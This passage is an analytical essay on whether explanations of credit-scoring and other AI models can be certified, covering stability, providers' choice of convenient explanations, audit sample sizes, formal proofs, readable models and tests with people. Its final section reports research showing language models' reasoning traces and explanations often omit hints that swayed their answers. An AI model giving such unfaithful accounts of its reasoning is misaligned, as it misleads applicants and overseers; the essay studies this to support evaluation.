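*ExSum* (2022) uses a similar decision tree to argue that "robustness generally conflicts with correctness". "Generally" seems too strong, because there is no conflict where the model behaves similarly on neighbouring inputs. For a linear model, for example, the same slopes are correct for every input.

Where there is a conflict, the supplier can often buy stability at the expense of faithfulness. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for SmoothGrad and a version of LIME, the Lipschitz constant is at most

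$$L=\frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the model's steepest gradient and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise the method adds to the input. Doubling the noise halves the bound. A supplier could meet almost any stability threshold this way, but the explanation would increasingly describe an average over people who don't resemble the applicant.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right balance depends on the purpose. A developer looking for bugs needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data may need explanations more stable than the model. US adverse action notices seem closer to debugging, because they must describe the factors the creditor actually scored. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that robust explanations should help people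 find faithful ones, since some findings should recur across different interpretations. That is a good reason to distrust a finding that disappears on a rerun, but it doesn't help with the two applicants at the €10,000 boundary.

Another option is to change the model. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, smooth the model so that its output changes only gradually as features are masked, and prove that a weakened form of stability follows. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) finds that attributions align better with nearby decision boundaries when the model is locally robust. Changing the model reduces the conflict, but the lender has to make its decisions with the smoothed model, because the guarantee doesn't cover the original.

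### The provider's choices

Random variation doesn't favour either side, but a provider who chooses among explanations can favour itself. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds skin cancer software and the doctors who use it both want to find its mistakes. A lender and a refused applicant who may want to contest the decision have opposed interests. The lender can influence the explanation through at least four choices:

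- The method. On one credit dataset, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, was only eleventh under SHAP.
- The settings, and the selection among results. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German credit data.
- The model. They trained a linear regression and a random forest that agreed on 94% of predictions in a diabetes dataset. The SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient on whom the two models agreed.
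- The reference data. In an artificial example with two population groups, comparing a person with their own group instead of with everyone shifted almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

The choice of model is especially hard to police because a dataset usually supports many models of about equal accuracy, which researchers call the Rashomon set. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the resulting "crisis of justifiability", in which one model denies a loan that an equally accurate one would approve. Models that agree on a decision can still have different explanations. On Taiwanese credit card data, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that the strongest and weakest predictors had similar ranks across models, while the ranks of the others varied a lot. The paper advises extra scrutiny before a lender uses these unstable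 features in explanations to customers.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations can't do their job in adversarial settings. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People need explanations to contest a decision or do better next time, and a false explanation is no use for either.
2. A complex model has no unique true reason for a decision, only many defensible summaries of its behaviour.
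3. A provider can therefore pick the summary that suits it, and nobody can show that the choice was wrong.
4. An examiner with enough access to check the explanations could test the model directly, so the explanations are redundant.

Providers can also make explanations misleading on purpose, but the argument works without assuming that they do.

One reply is to fix the method, settings and reference data in advance. This weakens step 3 a lot, because the lender could no longer choose a convenient explanation after seeing the application. It also partly answers step 2, because a question that the regulator has specified can have a true answer even if there may be no unique true reason. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the rules and purposes of a disclosure can help justify that specification. Bordt and colleagues accept that researchers have found principled defaults for some settings,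 such as the size of the neighbourhood LIME uses around the applicant, and can rule out methods whose output doesn't depend on the model. But they doubt that anyone could justify a default for every setting. The lender would also still choose the model, so it could train twenty equally accurate ones and deploy the one that gives the least embarrassing reasons, although those reasons would at least describe the model it used.

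The other reply is to give auditors access. Step 4 is convincing for an examiner who wants to know whether the lender discriminates, because testing the decisions is a better way to find out than reading the lender's explanations. It is less convincing for the applicant, who can't test the model and still needs a reason that somebody has checked. Explanations may also save the auditor some work. In experiments, *XAudit* (2022) found that they substantially reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, though the theoretical worst cases remained bad. It leaves audits with incorrect explanations to future research, and these are the main concern when the provider has something to hide.

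### How much an auditor needs to see

Lenders may resist giving outsiders access to a valuable model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked whether an auditor could check the explanations with only a random sample of applicants and the decision and explanation each received. A group of customers who pooled their letters would be in this position.

They treat a local explanation as a region around the applicant plus a simple rule that should match the model within that region. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have an error above some tolerance $\gamma$. If $\lambda$ is the share of the population in the smallest region, the number of applicants that suffices is

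$$n\approx\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon_2}\Big)^{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma\,\epsilon_1}\Big)^{2}$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the precision and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. They also prove a lower bound that grows at nearly the same rate, $1/\lambda$. Combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't get around it, because in their worst-case construction a handful of people from each region provides no information at all.

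If an auditor checks a single explanation on 45 people from its region and finds no disagreement, the auditor can be about 90% confident that the error is below 5%, because $0.95^{45}\approx 0.10$. When the region covers one applicant in 1,000, finding 45 people takes a sample of about 45,000 applicants. That may be feasible for a regulator and a large bank.

But regions can be far smaller. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple dataset of nested spheres on which any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either has an error of at least one sixth or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is at most one person in 1.16 billion. They expect similar problems with gradient methods and LIME on images. Anchors, which produces if-then rules and tries to make them cover many people, should be easier to audit on tables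 with few features. SHAP falls outside their analysis because its numbers don't come with a region.

An auditor who can query the model doesn't have to wait for suitable applicants. They can invent 45 people inside the region and run the model on each, provided the parties agree on how to generate them. This makes query access close to a prerequisite for certifying anything more complex than a small table. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think greater access is the only solution but don't specify what type. They also stress that low error is necessary but not sufficient, since an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead.

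### Explanations with proofs

Formal explanations remove the need to sample. An abductive explanation is a set of features $S$ that guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take within an allowed range $\Omega(x)$:

$$\forall x'\in\Omega(x):\quad x'_S=x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x)$$

It is minimal if removing any feature from $S$ breaks the guarantee.

The earlier loan model computed a refusal score of 0.1, plus 0.6 for missed payments or a high card balance, plus 0.2 for a short history. Say the lender refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or more. An applicant with missed payments scores at least 0.7 whatever the other entries are, so {missed payments} is a minimal explanation. So is {high card balance}. {Short history} isn't an explanation, because it guarantees a score of only 0.3.

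For a neural network, software called a verifier has to prove the guarantee. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate this with a tiny network whose three inputs are 0, 1 and 1. They hold the last two inputs fixed, let the first vary between 0 and 1, and calculate the range of every neuron in turn. The winning class's score stays between 46 and 55 and the other's between 15 and 22, so the predicted class can't change. To find a minimal explanation, the algorithm starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time, using the verifier to check whether the guarantee still holds without each one.

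Each of these questions is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Sampling is much faster but doesn't give the guarantee. Bassan and colleagues tested Anchors and another sampling method on three image datasets, and at most 25% of the explanations these methods produced were sufficient. Their own method achieved 100% but took an average of two minutes per image on handwritten digits and almost three hours on traffic signs.

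*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) report results on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits that show how the required computation grows.

| Source | Network | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels in explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 0.05 | 224 | 14 seconds |
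| Boumazouza and colleagues | Small convolutional network | 0.05 | 114 | 34 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | 3-layer convolutional network | 0.25 | 248 | 45 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | 7-layer convolutional network, about 230,000 activations | 0.25 | 452 | 4 hours |

The largest network has about 17 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and its developers trained it to be easy to verify. The last row averages only three images. For colour photos, the same type of network took over seven hours per image. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced explanations for a deeper but compact residual network, but had to use a weaker definition of minimality.

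An explanation that includes 452 of 784 pixels isn't much help. It is this large partly because the algorithm keeps a pixel when the verifier runs out of time, even though the pixel may be irrelevant. De Palma and colleagues therefore separate the pixels for which the verifier found a change that alters the output from those it couldn't resolve. On the 7-layer network, this gave 207 and 249 pixels respectively, and took about 74 minutes instead of four hours. A faster computer, a longer time limit or a different order of examining the pixels would give a different list. Two assessors might therefore produce different explanations that are both correct, though either could check the other's with a single verifier query.

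The proofs also apply only within the allowed range. In these experiments, each pixel could change only slightly, so the guarantee doesn't cover a very different image. This is less of a problem for lenders, because their models have fewer inputs and are often simpler. Algorithms can find abductive explanations efficiently for some types of model, including decision trees. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes how to compute them for gradient-boosted trees, where the guarantee can cover every possible value of the other entries.

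A proof is about the strongest evidence a certifier can get. The attribute has an exact definition, and nobody has to justify a pass mark for sufficiency, because the guarantee either holds or doesn't. The supplier has to rerun the proofs after an update. But the guarantee covers only sufficiency, so a proven explanation may not tell the applicant how to get a different decision. "Missed payments" is a proven explanation for the applicant above, yet clearing them wouldn't get the loan, because the card balance would still trigger the penalty. The lender can also choose which of the two proven explanations to send. It could be required to send all of them, but *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) points out that one input can have multiple explanations, and a large model may have far too many to list.

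### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that organisations should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so there is no mismatch between the two for a faithfulness test to measure.

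This would make certification much easier. An assessor could recompute a sample of decisions to confirm that the lender uses the published rules, and could compare the old and new versions line by line after an update. Bordt and colleagues expected that much of their criticism wouldn't apply to such models, though they knew of no research testing these models in adversarial settings.

Rudin considers the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy largely a myth for tables of meaningful features. Her best-known example is a short list of rules on age, sex and prior offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts. The claim is much less secure for raw images and text, where neural networks have had their greatest successes. A lender can settle the question for its own data by training both types of model and comparing their accuracy.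 If the readable model is one percentage point less accurate, it will make 1,000 more mistakes in 100,000 decisions, and the lender or regulator has to decide whether readability is worth the extra mistakes.

Rudin also argues that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) notes that algorithms can list the whole set for certain sparse decision trees, additive models and scoring systems. An assessor could use such a list to check whether most equally good models would have approved an applicant whom the lender's model refused. For neural networks, researchers can only search for individual models in the set.

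Another objection is length, since few applicants would read all of a 400-line rule list. A contract could cap the number of rules, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat. Even with a short list, it isn't always clear which reason to give. The earlier rule refuses anyone with debt above 40% of income or a missed payment in the past year. If an applicant has both problems and the notice has room for only one reason, the lender still needs a rule for choosing between them.

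Prototype-based networks are only partly readable. They justify a prediction by showing similar training examples, but the user can't tell from a few examples whether they were enough to determine the output. *Beyond L2* (2026) extends a method for finding sets of prototypes that provably guarantee the output.

People can also read a model correctly but misunderstand what it implies. For example, a scorecard might add points for having several credit cards and, on another line, for a high average account age. An applicant might open a new card to gain points, not realising that this lowers the average age of their accounts and loses them more points than the card adds. An assessor can count the lines on the scorecard, but would have to test applicants to find out how many make this mistake.

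## Whether people understand and use the explanation

Before testing whether applicants misread a scorecard, or whether loan officers can use an explanation, an assessor has to decide what to measure.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure and no people, as the tests of faithfulness and stability do. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations. Application-grounded evaluation has people do the real task, which for a lender means loan officers deciding applications. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes the benchmark at this level as how much explanations written by people help others with the same task.

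### Four outcomes

Tests with people can measure at least four different things:

| Outcome | What a tester might ask a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Do you feel that you understand why the model refused this application? |
| Understanding | Which entries does the model use, and which does it ignore? |
| Simulatability | Will the model approve this other application? |
| Better decisions | The model recommends refusal. Would you refuse? |

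Suppose the model refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income, and the explanation states this rule. The officers like the explanation, know which entries matter and predict every decision correctly. Then a clerk types an extra zero into an applicant's debt. An officer applies the rule, agrees with the refusal and never looks at the original document. The explanation passes the first three tests but doesn't help the officer catch the error. Conversely, a warning that an application looks unusual could help officers catch errors without helping them predict the model's decisions.

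To make better decisions with a model, people usually need to accept its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output even when it is wrong, and European standards writers have drafted a clause on testing for it.

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2018) defines it as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The paper distinguishes satisfaction from an explanation's "goodness", which independent judges can assess with a checklist before anyone uses the explanation. The version of its satisfaction scale used in *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) has seven items, each rated on a five-point scale.

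Users who feel they understand an explanation may not actually understand it. Shymanski (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users' ratings fell after they took a test of their mental model (their own picture of how the system works), presumably because the test showed them gaps they hadn't noticed. Surveys have the same limit. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* links perceived explainability to understanding, trust and reliance among 342 AI users in South Korea, but notes that self-reports can't establish whether the reliance was appropriate.

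Understanding and simulatability are closer to each other. *Alterfactual Explanations* measured both by asking participants how relevant each feature was and having them predict the AI's decisions. An officer who knows that debt and income both matter, but not where the cut-off lies, could do well on the first task and badly on the second.

### Predicting what the model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed an experiment to isolate the effect of explanations on simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's output. They ran 39 tests with trained undergraduates and collected 2,166 predictions. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's outputs, predicted its output for new inputs, studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and then repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the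 model's output and predicted the output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one.

In the forward test, the researchers chose cases so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. Otherwise, participants could have matched an accurate model's answers just by answering correctly themselves.

Before seeing the explanations, participants correctly predicted about 63% of the model's outputs for film reviews and 71% for personal records, from which the model predicted income. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income records (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20), but by only one point on film reviews. A method that compares the input with a similar known case raised accuracy by about 10 points in counterfactual tests but didn't help in forward tests. None of the other results was statistically significant. The paper reports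 twenty such comparisons, so about one would probably have reached significance even if no explanation helped.

Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7. On the income records, a combination of several methods got the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. Raising an individual rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. Ratings could therefore be somewhat informative, but a supplier couldn't use them in place of the prediction test.

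### Readable models and missed errors

If readable models make certification easier, it matters whether people can use them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this question, with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. In the first two experiments, the model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions for nearly every apartment.

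Participants who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than even people who saw no formula. This result is consistent with the concern about the 400-line rule list.

Better prediction didn't lead to better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. Based on the reported test statistics, the difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and between 0.3 and 0.4 in the second and fourth.

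This harm seems to depend on the interface. It did not appear in the third experiment, where participants recorded their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms essentially removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd apartment. A lender could use either remedy, for example by having officers write down a provisional decision before they see the model.

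### Do explanations improve decisions?

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies where explanations had helped, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one study, people detected deceptive reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, but the AI alone detected them 87% of the time. So any explanation that persuaded people to defer to the AI would have looked useful.

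The researchers therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people, and tested 1,626 participants on beer reviews, book reviews and law school admission questions. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations written by an expert didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

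On beer reviews and admission questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, which the averages had hidden. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes. Satisfaction was again a poor measure of whether the explanations helped. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw one type of expert explanation found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

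A test of decisions should report these two effects separately. Suppose that without explanations, loan officers accept 80% of the model's right recommendations and reject 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right ones and reject 30% of the wrong ones. They then agree with the model ten percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong.

| Share of recommendations that are right | Officers' accuracy without explanations | Officers' accuracy with explanations |
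|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 52% | 48% |

The officers behave identically in all three rows, and only the model's accuracy differs. A supplier could pass a test of overall accuracy by using the first row's model, then fail after an economic shock made the model less accurate. A contract could prevent this by setting separate minimums for how often officers accept right outputs and how often they reject wrong ones.

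### Newer evidence, including on language models

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the best summary of the older explanation formats. This meta-analysis pooled 33 studies of classification tasks, covering feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals. People who received AI recommendations with explanations outperformed unaided people by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who received the recommendations alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the beer review experiment, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of five or six percentage points, 0.09 standard deviations would be about half a percentage point.

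The true effect may be even smaller, because the estimate was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, not significantly different from zero, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The newer evidence therefore supports Bansal and colleagues' finding of little or no average benefit, but not the more pessimistic view that explanations usually make decisions worse. It doesn't address simulatability, because Haag excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output.

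These results also show why the comparison group has to see the model's output without the reasons. A supplier who instead compares officers using the whole system with unaided officers will probably find a sizable improvement, most of which comes from the model's recommendations.

Explanations that language models write in prose look more promising when people with AI are compared with people alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to extract 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and this gain was larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

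I don't think the result on explanations overturns the older finding. It comes from comparing experiments that used explanations with others that didn't, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as exploratory. The outcome measured was also improvement over people working *alone*, which would rise if explanations merely made people accept more advice from an AI that was better than they were.

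*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a November experiment, tests the second possibility more directly. Participants relied appropriately on the AI in 61.8% of trials when they saw only its overall advice, 63.9% when they also saw an explanation in ordinary language, and 66.9% when they saw both of these and separate advice for each type of input. They followed the AI more often, but were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

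Across all versions, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. If the groups were about equal in size, these figures imply that the AI was right roughly 75% of the time. In that case, someone who accepted all of the AI's advice would have been right more often than any of the groups.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar asymmetry on 122 low-confidence questions. One form of AI assistance made people more accurate on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly but gave no meaningful gain on the rest. The asymmetry didn't appear when people answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

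Some medical results are better. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that explanations were associated with more accurate judgments about radiology reports, although it scored the majority vote of several readers rather than each reader's own judgment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians agree with correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that dermatologists relied on correct advice only slightly more than on incorrect advice, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Those who trusted the system more made better use of its correct advice but were worse at rejecting its incorrect advice.

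Explanations can improve how people rely on AI in some settings, but a buyer can't infer that a particular system's explanations do so just because it provides them or because another system's explanations did.

### An acceptance test with 83 loan officers

Simulatability is probably the most practical of the four outcomes to put in a contract, because people's predictions can be checked against the model's actual decisions. For example, a buyer could have each loan officer read the model's explanations and then predict one of its decisions, and require at least 80% of the officers to be right.

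The two sides agree that a system whose true rate is only 80% should have at most a 5% chance of passing, and that one whose true rate is 90% should have about an 80% chance. A standard approximation gives the number of officers:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is the required rate and $p_1$ is the rate the supplier expects to achieve. The two constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. With $p_0=0.8$ and $p_1=0.9$,

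$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times0.4+0.842\times0.3}{0.1}\right)^2\approx 83$$

The pass mark is 73 correct predictions. The 80% system has a 4% chance of reaching it and the 90% system has a 79% chance, both calculated exactly.

A supplier who expects a true rate of 85% would need to test 368 officers for the same odds. A much smaller test, with 14 officers and no mistakes allowed, protects the buyer just as well, since $0.8^{14}\approx0.04$, but a system with a true rate of 90% would pass it only 23% of the time.

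As with reliability, the arithmetic is easy, but the requirement still doesn't specify which officers take part. Staff who helped to develop the system would probably do better than new recruits at another bank, so the contract has to define the group and let someone other than the supplier draw the sample. It should also rule out collecting the 83 predictions from only eight officers, about ten from each, because one officer's answers aren't independent of each other.

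If each officer predicts several decisions, "80% of officers" also needs a definition. Suppose every officer has an 80% chance of predicting each decision correctly, and an officer counts as successful with at least 16 correct answers out of 20. About 80% of the answers will be correct, but only about 63% of the officers will succeed.

The choice of cases alone could decide the result. If the model approves 85% of applications, an officer who always answers "approved" will pass the 80% threshold without reading the explanations. Hase and Bansal's balancing removes this shortcut but makes the threshold much harder to reach. In their experiment, even LIME on the income records raised accuracy only to about 82%. A supplier would need about 2,400 officers to show reliably that 82% exceeds 80%, so the threshold may be out of reach on a balanced test.

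Training also affects how well people use an explanation. Hase and Bansal's participants had all taken a course in computer science or statistics, and some still found it hard to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples. A supplier who coaches officers for a full day and tests them at the end of it may get a result that branches won't reproduce a month later.

An update changes the model the officers use, so the test may need to be repeated. If it takes each officer an hour and the lender retrains the model monthly, the repeats would take about 1,000 working hours a year. Officers who took an earlier test have also learned an older version of the model, which could help or mislead them. A supplier that pays for the repeats has a reason to delay useful updates, while a buyer that pays has a reason to skip the repeats. The contract could require a new test only when, say, more than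 5% of decisions or reasons change on a fixed set of applications, though nobody has shown that 5% is the right trigger.

Automation might make repeat tests cheaper. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's outputs using explanations, and treats its success as an estimate of how useful the explanations are to people. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanations. If the model can predict the output from the application alone, a useless explanation would get a good score. Automated tests might flag updates that need a new human test, but I wouldn't let them replace that test.

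Testing whether explanations improve decisions would require far more officers. If explanations improve accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, as in Haag's meta-analysis, an experiment with the same error rates would need about 1,530 officers with explanations and 1,530 without.

### The comparison with usability

Engineers already assess usability, which depends on people. The international standard ISO 9241-11 defines it in terms of specified users, specified goals and a specified context of use, which are close to the details left open in the definition of an explanation. Usability can be ambiguous too, and Chazette and colleagues cite Wixon's observation that some developers take it to mean long-term efficiency and others simplicity. Project teams deal with this ambiguity by agreeing on users and tasks.

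Medical devices offer a stricter precedent, because a confusing infusion pump can kill a patient. In guidance published in 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration advised manufacturers to test the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm. It recommended at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, training similar to what real users get, and some delay between training and testing. These recommendations answer two of the questions that the figure of 83 does not.

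A test with fifteen people can't measure a success rate very precisely, but it has a 79% chance of revealing an error that one user in ten would make. The manufacturer then has to investigate each error and judge whether a design change would reduce the risk. This suggests a different kind of requirement for explanations, in which the supplier watches a small group of officers use them, finds out why the officers make mistakes and fixes what it can. An outside assessor could review that work without anyone having to justify a pass mark, but the certificate would again cover only a process.

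The analogy holds fairly well for understanding and simulatability. One test checks whether a nurse sets the right dose, and the other checks whether an officer correctly predicts the model's decision. Both have a known answer, and both need repeating when a change to the product could affect how people use it. The main practical difference is that a pump's controls may stay the same for years, while a lender may retrain its model every month.

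The comparison with the pump is much weaker for appropriate reliance. The pump's designers know what the nurse should do, but a lender doesn't have a list of its model's mistakes. If it did, it would correct them. Past loans help only partly, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A tester can plant errors, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with their three-bathroom apartment, but the result may not extend to other kinds of error. Loan officers who catch a debt figure with an extra zero could still miss a model that consistently underrates self-employed applicants.

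## Explanations that language models give of themselves

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a large language model that reads the whole file, including bank statements and a letter from the applicant, and writes both the decision and the reasons for it. The explanation now comes from the model it is supposed to explain, and it will be fluent whether or not it is accurate. The model learned from human writing, where high debt is a common reason for refusing a loan, so it can write "your debt is too high" even if the debt had no effect on its decision.

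Tests that alter the input also become harder. A tester can still replace a debt of €9,000 with a typical figure, but deleting "never" from "I have never missed a payment before" reverses the meaning. The tester also cannot delete the tone of a letter, because it depends on all of the words.

### Reasons before and after the answer

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer, so a tester can only check whether it accurately reports how the model reached the answer. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, comes before the answer and is part of the model's input when it produces the answer, so the trace may or may not have influenced it.

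Many current models write a long trace and then a shorter explanation for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two can diverge. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues suggesting that the trace may be more faithful. This is a problem for the lender, because refused applicants would normally see only the shorter explanation. A requirement has to specify which text it covers, because a good result for the trace wouldn't apply to the letter the applicant receives.

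### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that superficial cues in a prompt could sway language models' answers without being mentioned in the models' explanations. In one test, the correct option in every worked example was (A). The models tended to pick (A) for the next question too, and justified the choice with an argument about the question's content.

Researchers have since turned this into a measurement. Applied to the lender, it would go like this:

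1. Run the model on a set of applications and record the decisions.
2. Run it again with an irrelevant hint added, such as a note that a colleague would refuse this applicant.
3. Keep the cases where the decision changed to match the hint.
4. Count how many of those explanations disclose that the note played a part.

Anthropic researchers led by Chen ran a study of this type on reasoning models in 2025. The models disclosed the hints they had used in only 1% to 20% of cases, according to the summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). That paper also reports newer results by Young, who tested 12 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) and measured faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's score better than model size did. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, since the models, tasks and scoring rules may all differ.

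The scoring rules alone can change the result a lot. Suppose the note turns 200 approvals into refusals and 50 of the explanations mention it, so the disclosure rate is 25%. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a rerun without the note might have turned 40 of those approvals into refusals anyway. The note then accounts for only about 160 changes, and the rate is about 31%. If the grader counts only explanations that admit to *relying* on the note, and 20 of the 50 do, the rate falls to about 13%. Graders are often language models or simple text classifiers, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) is about how sensitive the scores are to the choice of grader.

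A contract could specify the hint, the correction for chance and the grader. But the less a model responded to irrelevant hints, the more applications it would take to show that it discloses them, because only cases where the hint changes the decision count. If the hint changes 16% of decisions, 100 usable cases take 625 applications. If the supplier improves the model so that the hint changes only 1% of decisions, they take 10,000.

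A low disclosure rate also doesn't show that the rest of the explanation is false. Von Arx and Deng argued in a 2025 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that a chain of thought can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful by such tests. One reason to agree is that a model can follow a colleague's note without any reasoning, but may be unable to solve a long calculation unless it writes out the steps. A chain of thought would then be most informative for the hardest tasks. The argument gets weaker as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

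*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planting hints, which are somewhat artificial. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justifies it with different reasoning each time. For example, it might answer "yes" to both "Is applicant A a better risk than B?" and "Is B a better risk than A?" Models trained to reason before answering did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

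### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

Another test changes the reasoning trace instead of the question. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes into it, or paraphrased it, and then had the models answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises this work as showing that models can still reach the correct answer when their reasoning is cut short or contains inserted mistakes.

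Suppose the lender's model writes ten lines of reasoning and then refuses a loan. The tester keeps only the first three lines and asks for a decision. If the model still refuses, the other seven lines weren't needed. In another run, the tester changes the debt in line four from €9,000 to €900. If the decision stays the same, either line four had no effect on it, or the model detected the error and used the original file without saying so.

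If changing a trace doesn't change the model's answer, researchers usually count that as evidence that the trace is unfaithful. This is reasonable if the trace is required to cause the answer, but less so if it is required to describe how the model got there. A person can do a sum in their head and then write out the same working for someone else. Changing what they wrote wouldn't change their answer, even though the working was accurate. The test can also mislead in the other direction, because a trace that ends with "so the answer is refuse" may determine the decision even if the lines before it were irrelevant.

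*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* separates the two effects by measuring how necessary and how sufficient the reasoning steps are, much like the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests for rationales. The method needs only API access to the model, so it would suit an outside assessor.

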